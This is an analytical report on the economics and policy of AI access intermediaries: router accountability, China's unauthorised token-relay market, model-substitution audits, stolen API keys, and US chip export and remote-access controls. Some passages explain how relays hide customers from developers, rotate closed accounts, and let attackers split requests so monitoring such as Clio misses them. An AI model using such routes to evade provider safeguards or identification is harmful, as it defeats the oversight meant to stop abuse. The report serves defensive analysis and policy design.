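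Audits would test whether the intermediary does the checks it has promised, and could do so by sampling accounts and looking at what the intermediary knew about each. A $100,000 audit would take about 0.03% of the fees that Amazon and Google earned from Anthropic's sales in 2025, but nine-tenths of the fees of a router with $2 million in sales. Smaller audits for smaller firms would help, though an attacker might then look for the smallest firm. The developer shouldn't do the audit itself, since it would see the customer list of a company it competes with. An independent auditor could tell the developer only whether the checks were adequate.

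Liability would give an intermediary a reason to check its customers even if no one monitored it. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock already require customers to cover claims against Anthropic that arise when they or their users break its usage policy, and the usual limit of 12 months' fees doesn't apply. OpenRouter's terms similarly make its users cover claims against OpenRouter. These terms protect the companies higher up the chain, but the customer at the end of it may be the attacker, who is unlikely to pay. They also don't give the victim a claim against an intermediary that failed to check.

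A law could create such a claim. If it made the router in the example pay for every attack, the router would still expect to owe $500,000 after doing its checks, or about $500 per customer. The bank's engineer, whose work is worth $10,000, would pay a fee that high, but a volunteer would not. If the law instead made the router liable only when it had skipped a required check, the router could avoid liability by spending $17,300. It would have good reason to do so even if investigators traced only one attack in 20, since skipping the check would then cost it $50,000 on average. The second rule looks much better for access, provided a regulator or court can define an adequate check.

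The remaining option is to pass the customer's identity to the developer. OpenRouter already tries to tell developers which country a request comes from, but warns that the location is sometimes wrong. It also lets customers use their own account with the developer, and charges no OpenRouter fee on the first $25,000 of use a month. The developer then bills the customer directly and can apply its own checks. But customers have to open an account with each developer, which removes much of the convenience of a router. They also lose some privacy, and the router reveals its customers to companies that could sell to them directly.

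A pseudonym would avoid most of this. The intermediary would attach a stable code to each customer's requests and keep the name to itself. The developer could link suspicious requests, ask the intermediary to investigate one code, and have that customer cut off without affecting the others. Sun and colleagues propose something similar to keep customers' stored text apart, and estimate that it would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5%. None of the developers they examined yet enforces such a code. Separate workspaces could not replace it, because Anthropic allows only 100 per organisation and OpenRouter has more than 10 million users.

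Combining pseudonyms with liability for skipped checks would probably achieve most of what full identification could, with less harm to privacy and competition. It would not catch someone who opens accounts with several intermediaries and gets a different code from each. Linking those accounts would require an identifier shared by all the intermediaries, which would also let developers track honest customers across services.

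## The unauthorised resale market

Some intermediaries resell access to a model without the developer's permission. The customer sends requests to a relay, which forwards them through accounts it controls, so the developer doesn't learn who the customer is. In China, where much of this trade takes place, people call the relays transfer stations. The relays often charge far less than the developer does, even though forbidden goods tend to cost more than legal ones.

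### Roles and prices

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which most participants run only one or two links. Account suppliers collect accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers and payment cards used for them. A relay spreads its customers' requests across a pool of these accounts and replaces the ones that developers close. Secondary resellers buy from the relay at wholesale prices and sell to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. The final buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, technology workers and companies.

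Many of these buyers couldn't buy directly from the developer. Anthropic doesn't sell to users in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused firms elsewhere that are majority-owned by companies based in China. Relays generally break Chinese rules too, since AI services there must register and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that small relays mostly go unpunished.

The market operates fairly openly. skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes an investigation Matt Lenhard published in July 2026. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a directory that runs a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relays he tracks together draw 3.6 million visits a month, but visits are a poor measure of sales, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how much relays sell. The blogger gogoduck912 says there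 were already more than 1,000 relay sites in December 2023.

According to Qian, relays sell tokens at 70 to 90% below official prices, usually charging one yuan for a dollar's worth. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%. A Chinese commenter on the forum thread *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* reports dozens of relays selling at a fifth to a tenth of official prices.

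Lenhard found a package that was much cheaper still, at 425 yuan (about $61) for the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit. The buyer got about $55 of credit for each dollar spent, a discount of 98%. The extract describes this as roughly "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but 0.13 is the number of yuan paid per dollar of credit (425 divided by 3,333).

Some relays charge as much as the developer or more. Zhang and colleagues found one that charged the official price for GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Buyers whom the developer refuses to serve may pay extra for access.

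### Charging for risk

Economists would expect such a premium. *Risks and Prices* (1986), a study of drug enforcement by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, treats the dangers of an illegal business as costs that sellers pass on to buyers. A dealer who may go to prison or lose a shipment charges enough to make the risk worth taking. Enforcement therefore raises prices, somewhat as a tax does, even if the police catch only a few sellers.

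Suppose a relay sells tokens that would cost $50,000 a month at official prices. The operator faces a 1% chance each month of losing $100,000 to fines, frozen payments and lost business. The expected loss is $1,000 a month, so the operator has to add 2 cents to the price of each dollar's worth of tokens to cover it. An operator who dislikes risk would add more.

A higher price reduces total spending in the market only if buyers cut their purchases by a larger percentage than the price rises. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, analyses this effect. If ε is the elasticity of demand, a 1% rise in price changes total spending by about (1 − ε)%. When ε is below 1, demand is inelastic, and tougher enforcement raises the price enough that buyers spend more in total while buying less. In a competitive market that money covers the sellers' costs,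 so more resources go into running the illegal trade and avoiding the authorities.

Say relays sell $100 million worth of tokens at 14 cents on the dollar, for $14 million, and enforcement raises the price by half, to 21 cents. If ε is 0.5, sales fall to about $82 million worth of tokens, but spending rises to $17 million. If ε is 2, sales fall to $44 million worth and spending drops to $9 million.

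Demand for relays is probably quite elastic. Bargain hunters who can buy from the developer won't pay a relay more than the official price, and nearly everyone can switch to an open-weight model. Buyers who need to stay anonymous have fewer alternatives. Enforcement may therefore shrink the market overall but have much less effect on the buyers who worry developers most.

### Why relays undercut the developer

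Reuter and Kleiman's theory still applies to relays, but it concerns only the part of the price that compensates the seller for risk. Drug dealers and chip smugglers also have to buy what they sell. A relay can get tokens for much less than the developer charges, or for nothing, so it can charge for risk and still undercut the developer, much as a dealer in stolen goods can undercut the shops.

Let r be the relay's price for tokens that would cost one dollar from the developer. It can be written as

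r = (1 − v)a + vz + k + e + m − g

Here, *v* is the share of requests that the relay secretly sends to a cheaper model. For each dollar's worth of tokens, the relay pays *a* for genuine access and *z* for the cheaper model. Servers, payment fees and support cost *k*. The charge for risk is *e*, the operator's profit is *m*, and *g* is any income from selling logs of customers' requests and the model's answers.

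The gap between subscription and API prices can make a relay's costs very low. On the SemiAnalysis figures given earlier, a $200 Claude plan provides up to about $8,000 of use a month at API prices, which works out at 2.5 cents per dollar's worth. A relay that shares one plan among many customers can come much closer to that limit than an ordinary subscriber. But Anthropic may close the account early. If the relay also pays $40 for the account, and the account lasts a quarter of the month, it gets $2,000 of use for $240, or 12 cents per dollar's worth.

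The table shows how a relay could arrive at the usual price of 14 cents. The amounts are invented.

| Part of the price | Cents per dollar's worth of tokens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine access for 75% of requests, at 12 cents | 9 | Shared plans reported, stolen keys documented; mix unknown |
| Cheaper model for 25% of requests, at 4 cents | 1 | Audits point to substitution at some relays; typical share unknown |
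| Servers, payment fees and support | 3 | Unavoidable, but unmeasured |
| Charge for risk | 2 | Expected from theory, unmeasured |
| Profit | 3 | Unmeasured |
| Income from logs | −4 | Alleged |
| **Price** | **14** | |

Besides shared subscriptions, relays draw on free trial credits, other people's unused quotas, and discounts meant for students or companies. Some sources may be technically legal, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Others, such as accounts opened with stolen cards, are plainly criminal. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

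The evidence that relays sell logs is weaker. A relay can keep everything that passes through it, and the records of coding agents would be valuable for training other models because they show real engineering problems and working solutions. Several Chinese developers say that cheap tokens only bring customers in and that relays make their money from the logs. Datasets of Claude's reasoning also circulate on Hugging Face with no clear origin. But Qian could not confirm that relays systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them.

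A discount of 80 or 90% is weak evidence that a relay is cheating its customers. Qian thinks that prices as low as a tenth of the official one depend on income from logs, but judging by the subscription figures, they probably don't. If the account in the example lasted the whole month, access would cost the relay 3 cents, and it could charge 11 cents without substituting models or selling anything else. Even with accounts that last a week, it could charge 20 cents.

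The price of Lenhard's package is harder to explain. At 1.8 cents per dollar of credit, it was less than the relay would pay for the same usage through a fully used Claude plan, even before its other expenses. The seller must have had a cheaper source, such as free credits or stolen keys, or was making up the difference elsewhere. Some buyers may also never use all their credit.

### What the audits found

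Relay customers can't see which model answers them, and they may not notice a cheap substitute from its answers, because it may do almost as well on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that one relay appeared to be selling in its place. The two scored 45% and 43% on a set of difficult science questions. There was a clear gap only on competition mathematics, where they scored 14% and 3%.

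Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences for relay addresses, then looked for other projects using the same addresses. They identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the services in depth by sending the same questions to each relay and to the official API.

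Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst results. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, it answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the relays. But on science and mathematics questions, one relay averaged less than 3 percentage points below the official APIs across eight models.

The researchers also tried to identify the models by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints (eight models at each of three relays), 11 failed the test. Two relays sold what they called GPT-5, but the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open-weight model. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

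Failing a fingerprint test doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model. A relay can also pass the test and still give poor service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three relays despite its collapse on medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but switched off its extended reasoning to save money. They also found no link between a relay's price and how much accuracy its customers lost, but 24 endpoints at three relays are too few to rule one out.

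A year later, in *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the developers and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the real model usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong, and they asked each question five times. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed clearly from the official API's on at least one model.

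The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price had nothing to do with being flagged, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of nine cheap relays and two of the ten others. The second round helps show whether the problems lasted, but it adds little evidence about price because it tested the same relays.

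One cheap relay got 41% of the Opus questions right in the first round, while the official API got all of them right. But the test could miss a relay that used a cheaper model for only some answers. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the budget model Luna, it flagged only 4% of cases.

The sample also differs from the market Qian describes. Wu and colleagues mostly required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excludes many Chinese relays, and they did not select services by whether the developer had authorised them. They also expanded the sample after seeing results from a pilot of cheap relays. A relay's hidden instructions can lower a model's accuracy, so a wrong answer does not prove that the relay substituted another model.

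Customers may also pay for more tokens than they expect. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API did for the same text. Relays sometimes add instructions, so the extra tokens may have been real. Wu and colleagues could check the bills of only one of the five, which did charge for the extra tokens. It priced Astra output at $7.50 per million tokens, 85% below OpenAI's price. It charged 40 cents for 188 short requests, including 11 cents for stored input, nearly all of it surplus. The output alone would have cost about $1.25 at OpenAI's price, so the real discount was closer to 70%. An extra 4,400 tokens would make much less difference on an agent's long inputs.

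### A better test for substitution

Hidden instructions make substitution harder to detect because they change a model's wording, which can make a relay appear to have swapped the model when it hasn't. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by looking at which tools a model chooses. The test, developed at the German research centre CISPA, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and asks it to schedule a meeting. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and these preferences seem to come from their training.

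The test uses 20 situations like this and repeats each one 50 times, both at the relay and at a trusted source of the real model. It then calculates

T = Σ (φᵣ − φₒ)²

where φᵣ and φₒ are the shares of all choices that went to a given tool at the relay and at the official source, and the sum runs over all the tools. To judge whether T is suspiciously large, the researchers pool the choices in each situation, deal them at random into two groups, and recalculate T. They do this 1,000 times and reject the relay if the real T is larger than 95% of the random ones. The whole test takes 1,000 requests and typically costs well under a dollar.

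The method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models tested. When the researchers added hidden instructions without changing the model, it raised a false alarm in one of 15 trials, compared with 10 and 8 for two older methods that analyse text. Those trials used only five small models, so these rates are rough. An adapted version of the fingerprinting method that Zhang and colleagues used raised false alarms in three of the 15 trials. At that rate, only about five of their 24 endpoints would have failed by mistake, whereas 11 failed in total.

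The test needs a trusted copy of the model, or access to the developer's API, for comparison. It can also miss a relay that substitutes another model only some of the time. A relay that served GPT-4o for half of its requests and GPT-4o-mini for the rest passed the test. A relay like the one in the price example, which substitutes a quarter of the time, might well pass too.

### Who bears the cost

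The clearest victims are people whose API keys end up in a relay's pool. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has investigated cases where thieves used exposed keys in a relay within minutes. The owners faced nearly $1 million in charges before anyone noticed and stopped the theft. Unit 42 says that victims are very unlikely to recover the money and that the bill can bankrupt a small business.

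At 14 cents on the dollar, a relay would collect about $140,000 for $1 million of stolen use. If the victim pays the full bill and serving the tokens costs the developer a quarter of their list price, as the SemiAnalysis figures imply, the developer spends $250,000 and keeps $750,000. Developers may well forgive some of these bills, but one that collects them has little financial reason to stop the theft quickly. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, wants developers to offer spending caps on keys, so that an application stops working when its spending reaches a set amount. A $500 cap would limit the owner's loss to $500 and the relay's revenue from that key to about $70.

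Developers also worry about copying. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese AI companies were distilling its models and that a single proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Even under the current cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, 20,000 accounts could together buy 250 billion output tokens a month, 250 times what the copier in the earlier example needed.

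A White House memo in April also described tens of thousands of proxy accounts as a tool for copying American models. Qian argues that both Anthropic and the White House misread the market, which mostly serves ordinary developers who want cheap or available tokens. The two views are compatible, since a network built for ordinary customers can also carry requests from a company copying a model. If relays do sell logs, a company could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests itself. It couldn't be sure of the data's quality, though, because a relay that substitutes other models for Claude also logs those models' answers.

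Attackers also use resold access. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted statement doesn't separate resellers from open models, so it doesn't show how much resold access contributes. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness.

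The discount matters little to a serious attacker, since the break-in in the earlier example cost only $422 at official prices. If a substituted model lowered the chance of success by a fifth, the attacker would lose $10,000 of the expected gain. The main reason to use a relay is that the developer can't tell who sent the request. If the developer closes the account, the relay moves the attacker to another one, perhaps with no noticeable interruption.

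Spreading requests over many accounts also makes an attack harder to recognise. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts, and it has caught a spam network in which many accounts sent similar requests. Qian points out that an attack divided into harmless-looking steps would be much harder to spot.

### What enforcement can achieve

Closing individual relays has a limited effect because the account suppliers and customers remain, so according to Qian a new relay can replace a closed one within hours. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time they finished writing, but the trade went on. gogoduck912 divides the market's history since 2022 into six phases, each of which ended when someone closed a loophole.

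Three years of closing loopholes don't seem to have raised the price of resold access by much. gogoduck912 describes one yuan per dollar of credit as a legendary bargain from the market's earliest phase, but Qian found the same rate common in 2026. The comparison is loose because the models and their official prices have changed.

Enforcement could do more by making accounts expensive to replace. In the price example, suppose the authorities close the relay once a month and each closure costs the operator $750 in lost sales and rebuilding. Spread over $50,000 worth of tokens, that adds 1.5 cents to the price. Now suppose that Anthropic finds the relay's accounts twice as fast, so each lasts half a week and provides $1,000 of use instead of $2,000. Genuine access then costs 24 cents instead of 12, and the relay's price rises from 14 to 23 cents. (The rise would be smaller if the relay could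 use up each account's weekly allowance before losing it.)

The relay could instead keep its price at 14 cents, but it would have to send 70% of requests to the cheaper model, up from 25%, and customers and auditors would be more likely to notice. The CISPA test caught both of the substitutes in its partial-substitution trials when they handled 70% of requests. Enforcement can make relays worse value even if it never eliminates them, and some customers will then switch to an official API or an open-weight model.

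If shared subscriptions become too expensive, relays may turn to stolen keys, which would shift the cost from the developer to the keys' owners. Lenhard similarly expects that as developers tighten identity checks, abuse will move to companies that build applications on the developers' models, since relays can also send requests through an unprotected support chatbot.

Developers can also make resale less profitable without catching resellers. If a $200 plan allowed $2,000 of use a month instead of $8,000, a relay would pay four times as much for the same amount of use. Honest heavy users would also get less for their money, which may be why developers haven't lowered the limits that far. For buyers who turn to relays because of price or location, Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper official access for academics, and partnerships in which a co-author in a supported country runs the tests.

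Neither measure would deter an attacker who wants untraceable access. But customers who come for low prices make up most of a relay's ordinary traffic, and if they leave, the attacker's requests become easier to find in what remains.

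## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to control than accounts, which a relay can replace cheaply. Chips are physical goods made by few companies, a smuggler who loses one has to buy another, and anyone training a large model needs thousands. Since the start of 2025, the US government has tried to control them with quotas, prices and licences.

### A quota for every country

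The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), it exempted 18 allies (including Britain, Japan and South Korea), barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, and capped sales to about 120 other countries. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of some models.

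The caps used a unit called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A capped country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The cap was the same for each of these countries regardless of population, so India would have had one H100 for every 28,000 people and Switzerland one for every 180. Data-centre operators that the government had vetted could import more.

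Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these imports would not count towards the country's cap. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) gives universities and research organisations as examples of who would benefit. It also reports that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that the bureaucracy would stifle competition without improving security.

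Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) gives the administration's reasons as harm to American innovation and diplomatic relations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped enforcing the rule but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026.

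The delay caused confusion about Chinese-owned companies outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the rule opened a way to ship them advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to these companies wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It is unclear how many chips the companies had received by then, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

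### Charging for sales to China

The Trump administration also tried charging for access. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and Nvidia and its rival AMD then promised the government 15% of the revenue, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*. But the Chinese government told Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

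In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, with 25% paid to the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the other conditions. BIS reviews licence applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received for domestic use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

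The government collects its 25% as a tariff. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that the chips go from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and Nvidia pays the duty there before sending them on to China. Importers can normally reclaim some duties when they re-export goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that this tariff cannot be refunded this way. The chips probably take this route partly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

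Suppose an H200 costs $30,000 and Nvidia passes on the whole duty. The chip then costs $37,500 in China, and any licensed buyer who values it at more than that will still buy it. The duty is the same for a shopping site as for a supplier to the Chinese army, so keeping the army supplier out depends on the licence.

Unlike a ban, a charge raises money and limits the price smugglers can ask, because a buyer with a licence has no reason to pay them more than $37,500 for an H200. Tom's Hardware also reports that officials hoped legal sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. But a charge gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. At $7,500 each, the duty would come to $6.6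 billion. The roundup also cites a New York Times investigation that found some approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, though this doesn't show that the money influenced the approvals.

Beijing turned out to be the bigger obstacle. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and H200 sales in the quarter to late July were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue because Beijing opposed the purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%*. Sales of licensed H200-generation chips reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, on which the duty would be at most about $600 million. Even then, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without giving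 a reason.

### The rules in force

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a new rule on remote access. BIS's *News and Updates* says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect three days later and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. This rule and the January rule on H200s together set the following requirements.

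| Destination | Requirement |
|---|---|
| China or Macau, chips up to H200 level | Licence, considered case by case on the January conditions |
| China or Macau, stronger chips | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies | Licence, considered case by case |
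| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for companies headquartered in the US, which must report monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, except for approved entities |

About 40 countries already needed licences before November, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The restrictions on remote access also cover companies from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

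The new system has no national caps and depends more on who owns the buyer and who will use the chips. Oddly, this means Tencent could get a licence for H200s in Shenzhen, but BIS would normally refuse the same chips for a Tencent data centre in Singapore.

Governments can also negotiate access. In July, BIS let the UAE's government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, noting that the country had reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE thus pays for access through investment instead of a duty.

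### The smuggling chain

In a typical smuggling scheme, a front company in a country with looser rules buys servers, apparently for its own data centre. A broker then arranges to send them to China, where a distributor sells them. The manufacturer may see only an ordinary customer in Malaysia or Singapore.

In November 2025, US prosecutors announced charges over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026, they charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). If the servers cost $40,000 per chip, that is about 60,000 chips. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each, according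 to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The total smuggled into China is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and that servers with Blackwell chips sold there for about 50% more than in the United States. These figures predate the H200 licences and the November rule, so they are a rough guide to the market today.

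A company can stay in business long after it comes under suspicion. BIS agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. BIS didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

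### Why smuggled chips cost more than legal ones

Like an unauthorised relay, a smuggler charges for risk, but the smuggler usually also has to pay full price for the goods. Let L be the list price, k the cost of brokers and transport, m the smuggler's expected profit, and s the chance that the authorities seize the chip. To cover the seizures, the smuggler has to charge

P = (L + k + m) / (1 − s)

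Suppose a smuggler buys a chip at its list price of $30,000, pays $3,000 for brokers and transport, and wants an expected profit of $6,000. If the authorities seize one chip in ten, the smuggler must charge $39,000 / 0.9, or about $43,300, which is 44% above the list price. If they seize one in five, the price rises to $48,750, which is 63% above the list price.

Relays undercut developers by using cheap subscriptions and stolen keys, but Nvidia sells nothing comparable to a subscription. A smuggler can't share one chip among many buyers who each think they own it, and a buyer can test a server to see whether it contains the right chips. To undercut Nvidia by much, a smuggler would have to steal the chips or buy them from someone desperate to sell.

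Large fines should deter established companies. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for illegally exporting $126 million of chipmaking machinery to China. BIS says that this penalty, twice the value of the goods, is the maximum the law allows. If a company makes a 20% profit on illegal sales, a one in ten chance of such a fine is enough to wipe out that profit on average. A front company with no assets has much less to fear, since it can't pay.

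The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that has passed the Senate, would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be between $25 million and $76 million. Such a reward might well tempt an employee or broker in the smuggling chain to talk, provided someone in the chain can pay a fine.

### Renting the chips

A Chinese company can use chips outside China by renting a cluster in, say, Malaysia and sending its data and programs over the internet. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said that several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had built their latest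 models on Blackwell chips. If so, the developers may have rented at least some of those chips abroad.

The November rule controls the renting of computing power through the supply of chips. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether any of them are Chinese-owned. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes the supplier knew of the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers indirect use, such as renting to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems,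 such as those of online shops.

Chips already in a data centre can also need a licence if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators already providing restricted amounts of computing have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

Customer checks are much easier to justify for chips and rented computing power than for resold tokens. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, 750 of them cost $16.4 million a year. A thorough $10,000 ownership check would add about 0.06% to that bill, whereas a $15 check used up most of the router's fees in the earlier example. Still, tracing who ultimately owns or controls a company can be difficult, and data centres may not want to tell a chip supplier who their customers are. The Diffusion Rule would have gone further in one respect. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced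 Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) interprets the rule to mean that cloud companies should, in some cases, have asked customers whether they planned to export the models they trained.

The cost to Nvidia is disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on revenue because many other customers were waiting. Both could be right, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers during a shortage, but the lost sales will matter more if supply catches up with demand.

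Congress may tighten the restrictions further. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to chips where that access could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The department would then no longer have to tie each restriction on renting to the movement or transfer of a chip.

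A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions on remote access and is closer to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips. The act as introduced would also have let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, objected that the act would limit the president's freedom to decide export policy, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

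### Checking where a chip is

One of the other two bills, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100t kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it, so it can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US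 Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles.

That is precise enough to detect a server smuggled from Malaysia to Shanghai. But a location check can't show who is logging in to the server, so controlling remote access still depends on the customer checks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software is free, which weakens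 the objection about cost, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date.

Some supporters of the bill also have a commercial interest in it. Sputnik names three companies that develop location technology and lobbied for the bill. The companies argued that verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

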